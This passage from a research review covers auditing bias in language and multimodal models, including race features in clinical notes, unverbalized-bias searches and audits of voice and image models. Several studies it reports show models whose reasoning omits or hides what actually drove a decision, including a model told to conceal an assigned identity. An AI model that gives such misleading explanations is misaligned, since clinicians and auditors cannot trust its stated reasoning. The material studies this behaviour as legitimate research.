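Here φ sets most values to zero, and the matrices W and W′ and the constants b and b′ are learned during training. The aim is to reconstruct h accurately from as few active features as possible, so that each feature represents one concept. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

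Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied this method to Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features. The published labels for these features came from general text and could be badly wrong for medicine. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on heart-valve replacements. The researchers therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels based on hospital notes.

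They collected discharge summaries from adults whose recorded race was Black or White, one per patient. For each feature, they took its highest value anywhere in the summary, then trained a probe to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. Even so, when used alone, the most predictive feature in each model, which represented African American ethnicity, had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. Both scores are clearly better than chance, but far too low to identify an individual's race reliably.

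The text that activated the feature helps explain how it could predict race when race was not stated. The feature responded to "Black" and "African American", and to conditions more common in Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from another company.

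They then tested whether the feature could change the models' answers. The models read 500 summaries of hospital stays, stated each patient's race, judged whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explained why. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Strengthening features for White identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

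None of the explanations mentioned race. In one example, the prompt made the 2B model write "African American" on the first line, and the model's answer changed from "no" to "yes". Its explanation cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. This fits other evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer.

The 51 and 80 points do not measure how the models treat Black patients in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace used a separate set of 100 summaries to choose the steering strength that produced the most "yes" answers relative to the loss of fluency. They also describe the intervention as changing only the patient's race, which is doubtful because the same feature responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. The comparison with White identity is also imperfect, because the features for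 it came from later layers. The experiment does show that each model links Black identity to violence and crime in a single feature, and that this feature can change a model's answer about a patient.

### Removing the feature

If the feature causes bias, setting it to zero should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, in which the models invented patients with a given condition. They compared zeroing the feature with instructing the models to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

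| Condition | Model | Before | With instruction | Feature removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removal worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The researchers then moved to realistic tasks, in which they wrote "African-American" or "white" into real hospital summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked whether patients in the Q-Pain cases should receive pain medication. To detect small effects, they measured the models' preference for "yes" over "no" in log-odds and compared it between the Black and White versions.

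The racial gap was 0.51 for uterine fibroids and between 0.15 and 0.20 in the other four tests, though not always to Black patients' disadvantage. In the pain cases, the 2B model favoured Black patients and the 9B model favoured White patients. If a White patient had a 50% chance of a "yes", a Black patient's chance would be 54% with a gap of 0.15 and 62% with a gap of 0.51.

This time the researchers removed every feature they could find for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap fell by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and did not change in the other three tests. The models' overall preference for "yes" or "no" changed by less than 3%. Removing race features from five layers at once did not help. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race did reduce the gap in four of the five tests.

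Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. When the prompt names only a condition, one feature may account for most of the link to race. A full note describes symptoms, past illnesses, treatment and social circumstances, and the features for each may contain some information about race. Removing them all would also remove what the model needs to assess the patient. An auditor who kept them would have to determine whether the model was using each one as medical evidence or as a proxy for race, which would defeat the purpose of using interpretable features.

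They did not test this explanation, and there are others. The autoencoders may miss some of the information about race. Earlier layers may also have passed on the stated race in a form that the removed features did not cover. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, also could not trace racial differences in Gemma 3 12B's activations to particular features. Their result and the earlier patching study both suggest that information about race is spread out, but neither shows that it is mixed with clinical information.

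A test developed for medical images could help settle this. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so removing age from an image model's activations might also remove real signs of glaucoma. In one dataset, the healthy people were younger than the patients. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed age and sex from the activations and retrained the glaucoma classifier, which lowered its AUROC by up to 0.09. Sharma then paired each diseased eye with a healthy eye from someone of similar age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis, and repeated the removal. This time the AUROC did not fall, which suggests the classifier had used age as a shortcut. Only 79 pairs were available, but larger datasets gave similar results once the pairs matched on both age and sex.

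For clinical notes, a researcher could pair patients who have a condition with patients of the same race who do not. If removing the race features still reduced accuracy, those features would probably carry clinical information. Sharma also found that a small neural network could still predict age after a removal that left every linear probe unable to do so, so information may remain even when a probe fails to detect it.

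### When internal associations and answers differ

A model's internal associations can contradict its answers. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four image-text models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four usually chose "male", even for jobs held mostly by women. They called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

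To measure the internal association, the researchers compared each image patch's activations with a balanced list of male and female words. A patch's score depends on how many of its 20 closest words are female, and runs from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female). For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply near the output. The scores correlated moderately (0.52) with those from a probe trained on pictures of visibly male and female people.

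Interventions showed that the association affects the answers. Removing a gender direction from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL reduced the number of nurses the model called female from 13 to 6 out of 20. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers for three occupations from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Marin-Llobet and colleagues did not find which components weaken the female association in later layers. Their word "suppress" may be too strong, because a model can associate flower shops with women without judging that the person in the picture is a woman.

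The difference matters when other software, such as image search, uses a model's activations directly. In a preliminary test, 70% to 80% of the reference pictures closest to the florists and preschool teachers showed women, so a search system might reproduce the female association instead of the model's male answer. However, the pictures of women were mostly indoor scenes and the pictures of men were mostly outdoor scenes, so similar settings could explain part of this result.

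Tripathy and Buckmann found a similar mismatch in mortgage decisions. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. Approval rates were equal, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the layers. Using this difference to steer the model towards one group at sensitive layers reversed nearly all decisions, but steering towards the other reversed far fewer. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering towards the second group reversed more decisions than steering towards the first.

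The steering added 5 to 40 times the average difference, far more than changing a name would, so it does not show that names affect mortgage decisions in normal use. The equal treatment was also easy to undo, which is the more practical concern. Tripathy and Buckmann made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer.

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, tried to measure bias from a model's internal associations alone. Their score is the absolute difference between a concept's similarity to one group and its similarity to another, so it does not show which group the concept is closer to. In Gemma 2 2B, "mental illness" scored 0.086 for rich versus poor, 0.082 for male versus female and 0.032 for White versus Black.

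The method was checked by ranking six topics in customer and film reviews, once by the internal score and once by the gap in how often the model recognised positive reviews. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.14 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.94 in Llama 3.1 8B. Six topics is a very small sample, but in Llama the topics that looked most biased internally tended to have the smallest gaps in the output. Internal scores can suggest which decisions to test, but can't replace testing the model's output.

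## Checking stated reasoning and searching for biases nobody listed

Most audits of a model's output test only the attributes the auditor thought of, usually race, sex and a few others, but other influences can matter more. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models on 3,000 short cases and found that the prestige of a source and the phrasing of the same facts changed decisions much more than demographic cues did. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), nine models recommended less intensive treatment when a patient's notes used stigmatising language.

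A model's chain of thought often leaves out the real cause of a decision, so reading it can fail to reveal a bias. When Ahsan and Wallace steered a model with a race feature, its explanations never mentioned race. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models that were supposed to choose activities at random favoured some of them. Their explanations rarely acknowledged this, and usually described the choice as random or as a best attempt at being random.

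### An automated search

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a search that addresses both problems. It looks for what they call unverbalized biases, meaning influences on a decision that the model's reasoning doesn't cite. Suppose testers add a concept, such as fluent Spanish, to one version of each application and remove it from the other. D⁺ is the set of applications that the model approves only with the concept, and D⁻ is the set that it approves only without it. The concept is an unverbalized bias if

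- D⁺ and D⁻ differ significantly in size, according to McNemar's test, and
- the model's reasoning cites the concept as a justification in at most 30% of the pairs in D⁺ and D⁻ combined.

This covers more than hidden bias as defined earlier, because the concept may be unrelated to a person's group and may even be a legitimate reason. The search has six steps.

1. **Sort the inputs.** The program groups applications with similar content into 10 clusters and takes three from each.
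2. **Propose concepts.** A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and lists features that might sway a biased reader. It also writes instructions for adding each feature, removing it and recognising it in the reasoning.
3. **Write the pairs.** A model edits the applications to make the two versions. A second model rates up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5, according to whether anything else changed. A concept stays in the search if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
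4. **Discard what the model already admits.** The tested model answers the original applications. If its reasoning cites a concept as a factor in more than 30% of them, the program drops that concept.
5. **Test in stages.** The first stage uses 20 applications from each cluster, and each later stage doubles that number. At every stage, the program drops concepts that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of flipped pairs, then applies McNemar's test to the others.
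6. **Stop early where possible.** The program divides the 5% significance level by the number of concepts it tests, so with 100 concepts the final threshold is 0.0005. Earlier stages have stricter thresholds (about 0.000001 when half the data are in), which stops repeated testing from producing extra false alarms. The program also abandons a concept once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

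The early stopping saves about a third of the requests to the tested model.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of each of 2,500 invented loan applications. The versions differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed between versions. In one pair, the reasoning treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

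The 12.4% is hard to interpret because the team collected one answer per version, and Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that some decisions flip even when nothing changes. The reported p-value implies about 350 flips, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. Religion has to account for only the difference, about 90 flips. If the reasoning had cited religion in all 90 and in no others, the rate would have been 26%, and the search would still have classified the bias as unverbalized. The actual rate of 12.4% is about 43 flips, so the reasoning must have left religion out of at least half of the 90.

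### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, the 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The significant effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The table shows six of these effects.

| Task | Model | Favoured version | Effect (points) | Cited in flipped decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
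| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal language | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Woman | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Correct English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Researchers had already manually identified the race and gender biases in hiring, using the same résumés. The preferences for Spanish, correct English and formal language were new. The preference for Spanish might reflect ethnicity rather than languages in general. In a follow-up with 200 résumés, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in four models, while adding French or German had little effect. But none of these results remained statistically significant after correction, and the follow-up did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which the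 search had found the preference.

Every significant gender result favoured women and every significant race result favoured minorities. There were 43 such results across six of the models, but many test the same idea in slightly different ways, so they are not all independent. The small differences Vohra and Ravikiran found in hiring and lending also favoured Black applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

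The search can miss the largest biases because it is designed to drop those that the model's reasoning mentions. In hiring, correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the search didn't report it because the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. In admissions, the search found no unverbalized biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because the model's reasoning discussed applicants' backgrounds so often that 69 of the 79 concepts were dropped before testing. Grok mentioned minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok may therefore be as biased as the other models, but its bias would be easier to notice.

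Training a model to reason did not remove hidden influences. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same base model, but only QwQ had reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each had three unverbalized biases in the loan task. The paper also reports that both models cited about 97% of the concepts that affected their decisions in their reasoning. This figure seems wrong, at least for QwQ, because the paper's breakdown shows that 25 of the 96 concepts counted as cited had not reached statistical significance.

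### Where the search can go wrong

Model-written edits often change too much. The quality check removed 42% of all concepts and 65% of those for hiring. One attempt to make applicants look older gave them twenty years of work history, which also made them more experienced. Removing such pairs avoids a false finding but leaves that version of age bias untested. The check is also imperfect. On a sample of 75 pairs, the judging model's rating was within one point of a human's 80% of the time.

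The line between flagged and unflagged concepts can also be unreliable. To see how much the wording of the edits mattered, the team rewrote the pairs for nine hiring concepts three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. Rewording didn't change the direction of any effect and usually changed its size by less than a point. But the four concepts the search had flagged in other models shifted decisions by an average of 1.6 points, while the other five, such as willingness to relocate, shifted them by an average of 2.0. All nine effects were positive, so part of the shift may come from how the edits are written rather than from the concepts.

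Deciding whether reasoning "cites" a concept also takes judgment. GPT-5-mini made this decision for the search and agreed with two of the paper's authors on 84% of 100 examples. In a separate check, the team instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed six because the judge classified the reasoning as mentioning the bias. However, the team had told the model to always approve one group and always reject the other, so this check is weak evidence of how well the search finds effects of three or four points.

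The 30% cut-off is arbitrary, but moving it slightly would not change much, because only 8% of the concepts that flipped at least one decision had citation rates between 20% and 40%. A bigger problem is that a concept counts as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. If a model writes that an applicant's ethnicity is irrelevant but ethnicity still changes its decision, the search can drop the concept, even though this reasoning is more misleading than not mentioning ethnicity at all.

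Finally, the search can find only what the proposing model suggests. Testers can add their own concepts to the list, which helps if they know the field well. Results also vary between runs. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time, but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice. It never found opposite biases in different runs.

### Whether biased answers come with biased reasoning

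Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured how often biased explanations accompany biased answers. Five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, answered questions from BBQ and explained their reasoning. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each explanation as biased or not. The correlation between the two kinds of bias was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias tested, and the researchers concluded that biased models do not always have biased thoughts.

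The link between biased explanations and biased answers may be stronger than the correlation suggests. The study counted every wrong answer as biased, even if the model had answered "unknown" when the story contained the answer. Mistakes in Llama's labels would also lower the correlation, as would a difference between how common biased explanations and wrong answers are. If 10% of explanations were biased and 30% of answers were wrong, the correlation could not exceed 0.51, even if every biased explanation led to a wrong answer.

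In the study's other, more informative experiment, the researchers put unbiased reasoning by the same model into the prompt, which generally improved answers, while biased reasoning made them worse. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, even though it may omit other causes. Arcuschin and colleagues showed that a model can easily omit a cause. They told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a radical Republican, which raised its rate of agreement by 32 points, and its reasoning mentioned this identity 48% of the time. When they also told it to hide the identity, the mentions stopped but the shift was 39 points.

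Medical reasoning can also ignore details of the case. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the severity, negations or demographic details in medical exam questions. On average across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 73% of cases. For instance, when a question about acute mountain sickness became one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not necessarily a mistake. But a clinician who read the reasoning would wrongly assume that the model had considered the new details.

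*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changed only patients' pronouns and found the opposite in some cases, where the diagnosis stayed the same but the reasoning changed. A model's stated reasoning can suggest what to test, but it doesn't reliably show how the model made its decision, whether or not it appears biased.

### Other ways to widen the search

An audit can also cover more situations rather than more attributes. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write everyday dilemmas based on a US survey of how people spend their time. In one, a parent chooses between giving a feverish child medicine and calling a nurse. GPT-5.4 then made each choice as 20 characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers tested 804 combinations of activity and attribute and kept 506 cases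 in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one case, only 25% of very conservative characters chose to complete the census online, while all characters in the other political groups did.

The 506 cases can't show how common bias is, because GPT-5.4 could rewrite a dilemma up to three times if it produced no difference, and the researchers did not correct for these extra attempts. With four attempts at the 5% level, chance alone could produce about 150 cases. Most of the differences are probably real, though, because the groups' choices fell in the same order in more than 90% of the 306 cases that the team repeated on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. But all three models used the same characters, whose personalities and preferences a model had written, so the stereotypes may lie in those descriptions rather than in the choices. The models were also playing patients, which is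 a different task from diagnosing them.

Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 US adults which cases most needed review. People agreed on repeated comparisons only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some dismissed differences that matched their stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Public opinion can draw attention to cases that experts overlook, but it is a poor way to decide which differences are acceptable.

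*Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (Haider, Gorti and colleagues, 2025) used multi-hop question answering, in which a model must combine several sources to reach an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jamba 1.6, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 each read three social media posts and explained how belonging to a group defined by age, race, gender or income affects someone with a mental health condition. The paper looked for biases that appear only when a model connects identity with illness, or when several parts of a person's identity combine.

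The method may be useful for finding questions to investigate, but its scores can't show how biased the models are. Each question asked how a characteristic "positively" or "negatively" affects the person, which assumes an effect and invites stereotypes. Only four tags in the collected posts identified someone as Black, and Claude wrote artificial posts to fill the gaps, including 176 for the questions about race. The demographic bias scores ranged from 0.30 for Claude to 0.59 for Jamba, but the paper doesn't define the score. It also reports that example questions from BBQ reduced bias by 66% to 94%, whereas its table gives reductions from 26% to 100%.

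*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest medical equivalent of an automated search. An attacking model rewrites a health question by changing the patient's identity, language or emotional tone, or by adding misleading hints. It repeats this until the tested model gives a biased answer or the attempts run out. Hints designed to trigger cognitive biases changed the recommendation in 81% of the fairness tests across 15 models. This figure can't be compared with an ordinary flip rate, because repeated attempts make it more likely that an answer will change by chance. With five attempts, a model that changed 10% of its answers at random would fail 41% of the tests.

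### What a search of psychiatric decisions would need

No published study appears to have run an open-ended search for bias in psychiatric decisions. Pendse and colleagues came close with their audit of psychiatric diagnosis, but they chose its 39 demographic groups in advance. Haider and colleagues also fixed their list of characteristics. Pan and colleagues covered general health questions rather than psychiatric decisions.

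A search would need many more cases than Pendse's 97. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated that with 1,600 cases, their test could reliably detect effects as small as 4.6 points, assuming that 20% of decisions flipped and the corrected significance level was 0.001. The same formula gives a minimum of about 19 points for 97 cases. That would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in McCalla and colleagues' eating-disorder study, but not any of the unverbalized biases in the table above. The cases should also be realistic and include borderline ones. The model could rate how likely each diagnosis is, since the method doesn't require a yes-or-no decision.

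Clinicians would have to judge which influences are legitimate. A loan applicant's religion has no bearing on repayment, but homelessness or a recent bereavement can be a good reason to change a psychiatric risk assessment, even if the model's stated reasoning omits it. Clinicians should decide this before seeing the results, so that they don't explain away differences that match their expectations. They would also need to check the edited notes, because removing a patient's homelessness may remove the explanation for poor sleep or missed appointments. The results should include both stated and unstated biases, because both can harm patients.

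Two clinicians may not be enough to judge whether changes in a model's answers are harmful. When Xu and colleagues asked two clinicians to do this, their individual estimates ranged from 17% to 33% of the changed answers, and they agreed on only 13%.

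## Bias that enters through images, voice and video

Most of the tests described so far edit text, for example by deleting the word "Black" from a clinical note and leaving everything else unchanged. Testers can't remove race from a photograph or age from a voice in this way. Multimodal models therefore receive cues to a person's group even when the record doesn't include it, and testers need other ways to find out whether those cues affect the output.

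### How a model combines its inputs

Developers add inputs because they often improve accuracy. In *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025), a model for detecting depression had an F1 score of 0.564 with text alone, 0.720 with audio added and 0.789 with video as well. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model detects with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and ranges from 0 to 1.

An encoder first converts an image or recording into numbers, which many chat models feed into the language model alongside the prompt. Other systems encode each input separately and pass the combined numbers to a small classifier. A third design, based on OpenAI's CLIP, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an X-ray's numbers are closer to those of its own report than to those of another patient's. To diagnose pneumonia, the model compares the X-ray with "The patient has pneumonia"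 and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the closer match.

In their review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) say that CLIP-style training can itself add bias. For each patient's image, the training treats every other patient's report as a mismatch, so the model learns to separate patients who have the same illness. The review argues that this harms minority patients most, because of how language models shorten their notes before training. It also cites an audit of four chest X-ray models in which further training raised accuracy but left the gaps between groups as wide or wider. The review concludes that bias from this stage "cannot be removed afterward", but its discussion of the audit calls this a strong hypothesis, and four models are too few to support a firmer claim.

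### Cues that nobody can delete

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task on which human readers did no better than chance. Mehda and colleagues write that nobody has explained how the networks do it, so developers don't know what they would have to remove from the image.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same ability in CheXzero, a CLIP-style model that learned from X-rays and their reports without demographic labels. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations and tested it on 480 chest X-rays. The AUROC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance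 on race. The comparison favours the model, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that race affects the model's diagnoses.

Asking a model directly is a poor way to find out what it can detect. In *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025), three commercial models all refused when asked to guess race from chest X-rays. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), Qwen3-Omni named a speaker's gender correctly 98.3% of the time but the accent only 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. A model that can't name an accent may still react to it, just as OLMo 2 reacted to African American English without guessing that the user was Black.

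### Matched faces and voices

For images, the closest equivalent of a counterfactual pair is two versions of one photograph. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photos of people at work and used an image model to change only the face. They made ten versions of each photo, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, then tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

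When the models had to choose which of two versions of a photo showed the higher earner, they generally favoured men. They often preferred White men and rarely chose Black women. In 79% of the pairings between groups, Gemini almost always chose the same group. But the two versions differed only in the face, so a model that had to choose had little other information to use. When the models recommended a salary from one photo and a short biography, the direction of the racial gap varied by model and occupation.

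In an earlier benchmark with ordinary photos, Gemini's salary estimates for Black people diverged from its overall estimates by 19.4 on the study's scale, compared with 3.9 for the matched, edited photos. Clothing and background may explain much of the larger figure, although the two sets of photos also differ in other ways. Face editing is also imperfect because it can change a person's apparent age or expression.

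Testers can check for voice bias by having different synthetic speakers read the same words. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) turned 170 clinical cases into speech in 36 voices and asked six models whether each patient needed surgery. The table shows how often four of the models recommended surgery when they answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Text | Young voice | Older voice | Male voice | Female voice |
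| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 25.3% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6% | 85.3% | 73.5% | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 53.9% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 93.5% | 83.7% |

In three of these models, switching from text to speech changed the recommendations more than the speaker's age or gender did. With chain-of-thought reasoning, none of the six models showed a significant gender gap, but five showed a significant age gap. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B the age gap reversed, and older voices received more recommendations for surgery.

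The age gaps may come from differences in the recordings rather than age itself. The older synthetic voices were harder to understand (speech recognition software got 8.9% of their words wrong, compared with 6.1% for young voices), and their recordings were about eight seconds longer. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B was also very sensitive to small changes. When it was given automatic transcripts of the recordings instead of the original text, its rate of recommending surgery fell from 97.6% to 14.8%, even though only about 6% of the words were wrong, so a few unclear words in the audio could also have changed its recommendations.

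A gender-neutral voice is a useful control for testing whether a speaker's gender causes bias. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) converted speakers' voices to gender-neutral ones, and the models' answers kept their male-oriented pattern. The speakers' gender was therefore probably not the cause, and the paper suggests that the speech encoder may be. Real recordings avoid the flaws of synthetic speech, though real speakers differ in more than accent. In *VIBE* (2026), which used real recordings, accent significantly affected the answers of each of the eight audio models on at least one of five open-ended tasks.

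### Removing or swapping one input

Testers can also rerun a finished model with one input left blank. If the gap between groups disappears without the audio, it probably came from the audio. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) describes this method in an audit of a TikTok moderation model that combines video frames, speech and on-screen text.

Subasi and Chudziak also point out the main weakness of testing for bias by removing an input. Without that input, a model can become unable to tell cases apart and give everyone the same answer, which makes the gap between groups disappear. Testers therefore have to check that the model still works without the input. Subasi and Chudziak also use a probe to predict the group from each encoder's output, with shuffled labels as a control.

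Their audit found that the model receives less of the text from Vietnamese clips than from English ones. This disparity arises before the model processes anything, because the system keeps only the first 64 word pieces of each clip's text, and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into these pieces, breaks Vietnamese into more of them than English. A limit on transcript length could affect interviews with patients in the same way. The model's final decisions showed no significant gap between language groups, but the smallest group had only 12 harmless clips, of which the model wrongly flagged two.

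A cross-input test keeps the image the same and changes the text's description of the patient. When Yang and colleagues added patients' demographic details to CheXzero's prompts, the gaps narrowed for some findings, such as lung opacity, but not for pneumonia.

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested an extreme version with no image. Each prompt included a false statement that one image was attached, a description of the user (for example, "I am a 65-year-old white man") and a request for a diagnosis. Vohra sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could leave the diagnosis empty, which was the only correct answer. The table shows the most common diagnosis for some of the descriptions and how often the model gave it.

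| User | GPT-5.4, chest X-ray | GPT-5.4, skin mole | Claude Opus 4.7, skin mole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No description | Pneumonia, 7% | Benign mole, 16% | None |
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung, 54% | Benign mole, 47% | Benign mole, 3% |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Benign mole, 43% | None |
| White man, 65 | COPD, 41% | Melanoma, 40% | Melanoma, 94% |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Harmless growth, 58% | None |

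Gemini almost always declined, with or without a description. Claude's result changed when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", and it then declined all 100 times for the 65-year-old White man. The same change in wording barely affected GPT-5.4's result.

Vohra notes that these answers could reflect real differences in prevalence, because melanoma is more common in older White men and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black Americans. But prevalence can't justify diagnosing melanoma 94% of the time without seeing the mole. Of Claude's 94 melanoma-type answers, 62 had a disease in the diagnosis field and an acknowledgement in the explanation that the image was missing. A clinician who read the explanation would notice the problem, but software that collected only the diagnosis would leave out that warning.

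The study doesn't show how much a description sways these models when they do receive an image. Testing that would require sending the same scan with different descriptions and comparing the diagnoses.

### Chest X-rays and skin photographs

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero's errors with those of three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. CheXzero was about as accurate overall, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings. But its rate of missed findings differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between White men and Black women. On a much larger dataset from Boston, the model wrongly called women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 healthy more often than others. Groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms, as a badly placed decision threshold would produce.

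The comparison with radiologists is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 images could hardly produce. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate evidence. If the test images had the same racial mix as the full dataset, only about 36 came from Black patients.

One result from a Spanish dataset is also less certain than reported. The rate at which the model missed multiple nodules differed by 24.1 points between women and men, with a reported interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed this finding, so a realistic interval would extend at least 15 points in each direction. The broader pattern is more convincing because the gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of the 48 findings tested.

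Examples in the prompt can also create gaps between groups. Developers often show a model a few labelled images before asking about a new one, which is cheaper than fine-tuning. *BiasICL* tested how this affects three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the examples made cancer look more common in one skin-tone group, the models predicted cancer more often for new patients in that group. The difference between skin-tone groups shifted by up to 30 percentage points, while the difference between women and men in chest X-rays shifted by up to about 10. Skin tone may have had more effect because the models could identify it more reliably than sex.

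Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o predicted cancer at similar rates for light and dark skin. With examples, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin, even though cancer was equally common in both groups of examples. Adding examples also raised its F1 score for dark skin and lowered it for light skin, even when every example showed light skin. The test set had only 52 images per group, so 10 points is about five images. Still, the result is a good reason to recheck error rates by group whenever the examples in a prompt change.

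### Depression from words, faces and voices

*FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested two small image-text models, Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion), on two mental-health datasets. One was E-DAIC, which contains 275 clinical-style interviews labelled with PHQ-8 scores. The other contained 44 sessions in which 11 people talked to a wellbeing coach, labelled with the participants' own mood ratings.

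The researchers used other software to measure facial movements, gaze, pitch and loudness, then wrote the most informative measurements into the prompt as text. The models received no video or sound, so that errors in seeing or hearing would not be mistaken for biased reasoning. The results therefore don't show how these models respond to an actual face or voice. The prompts also included demographic details such as gender and race, so a gap between groups could come from those labels rather than from the measurements.

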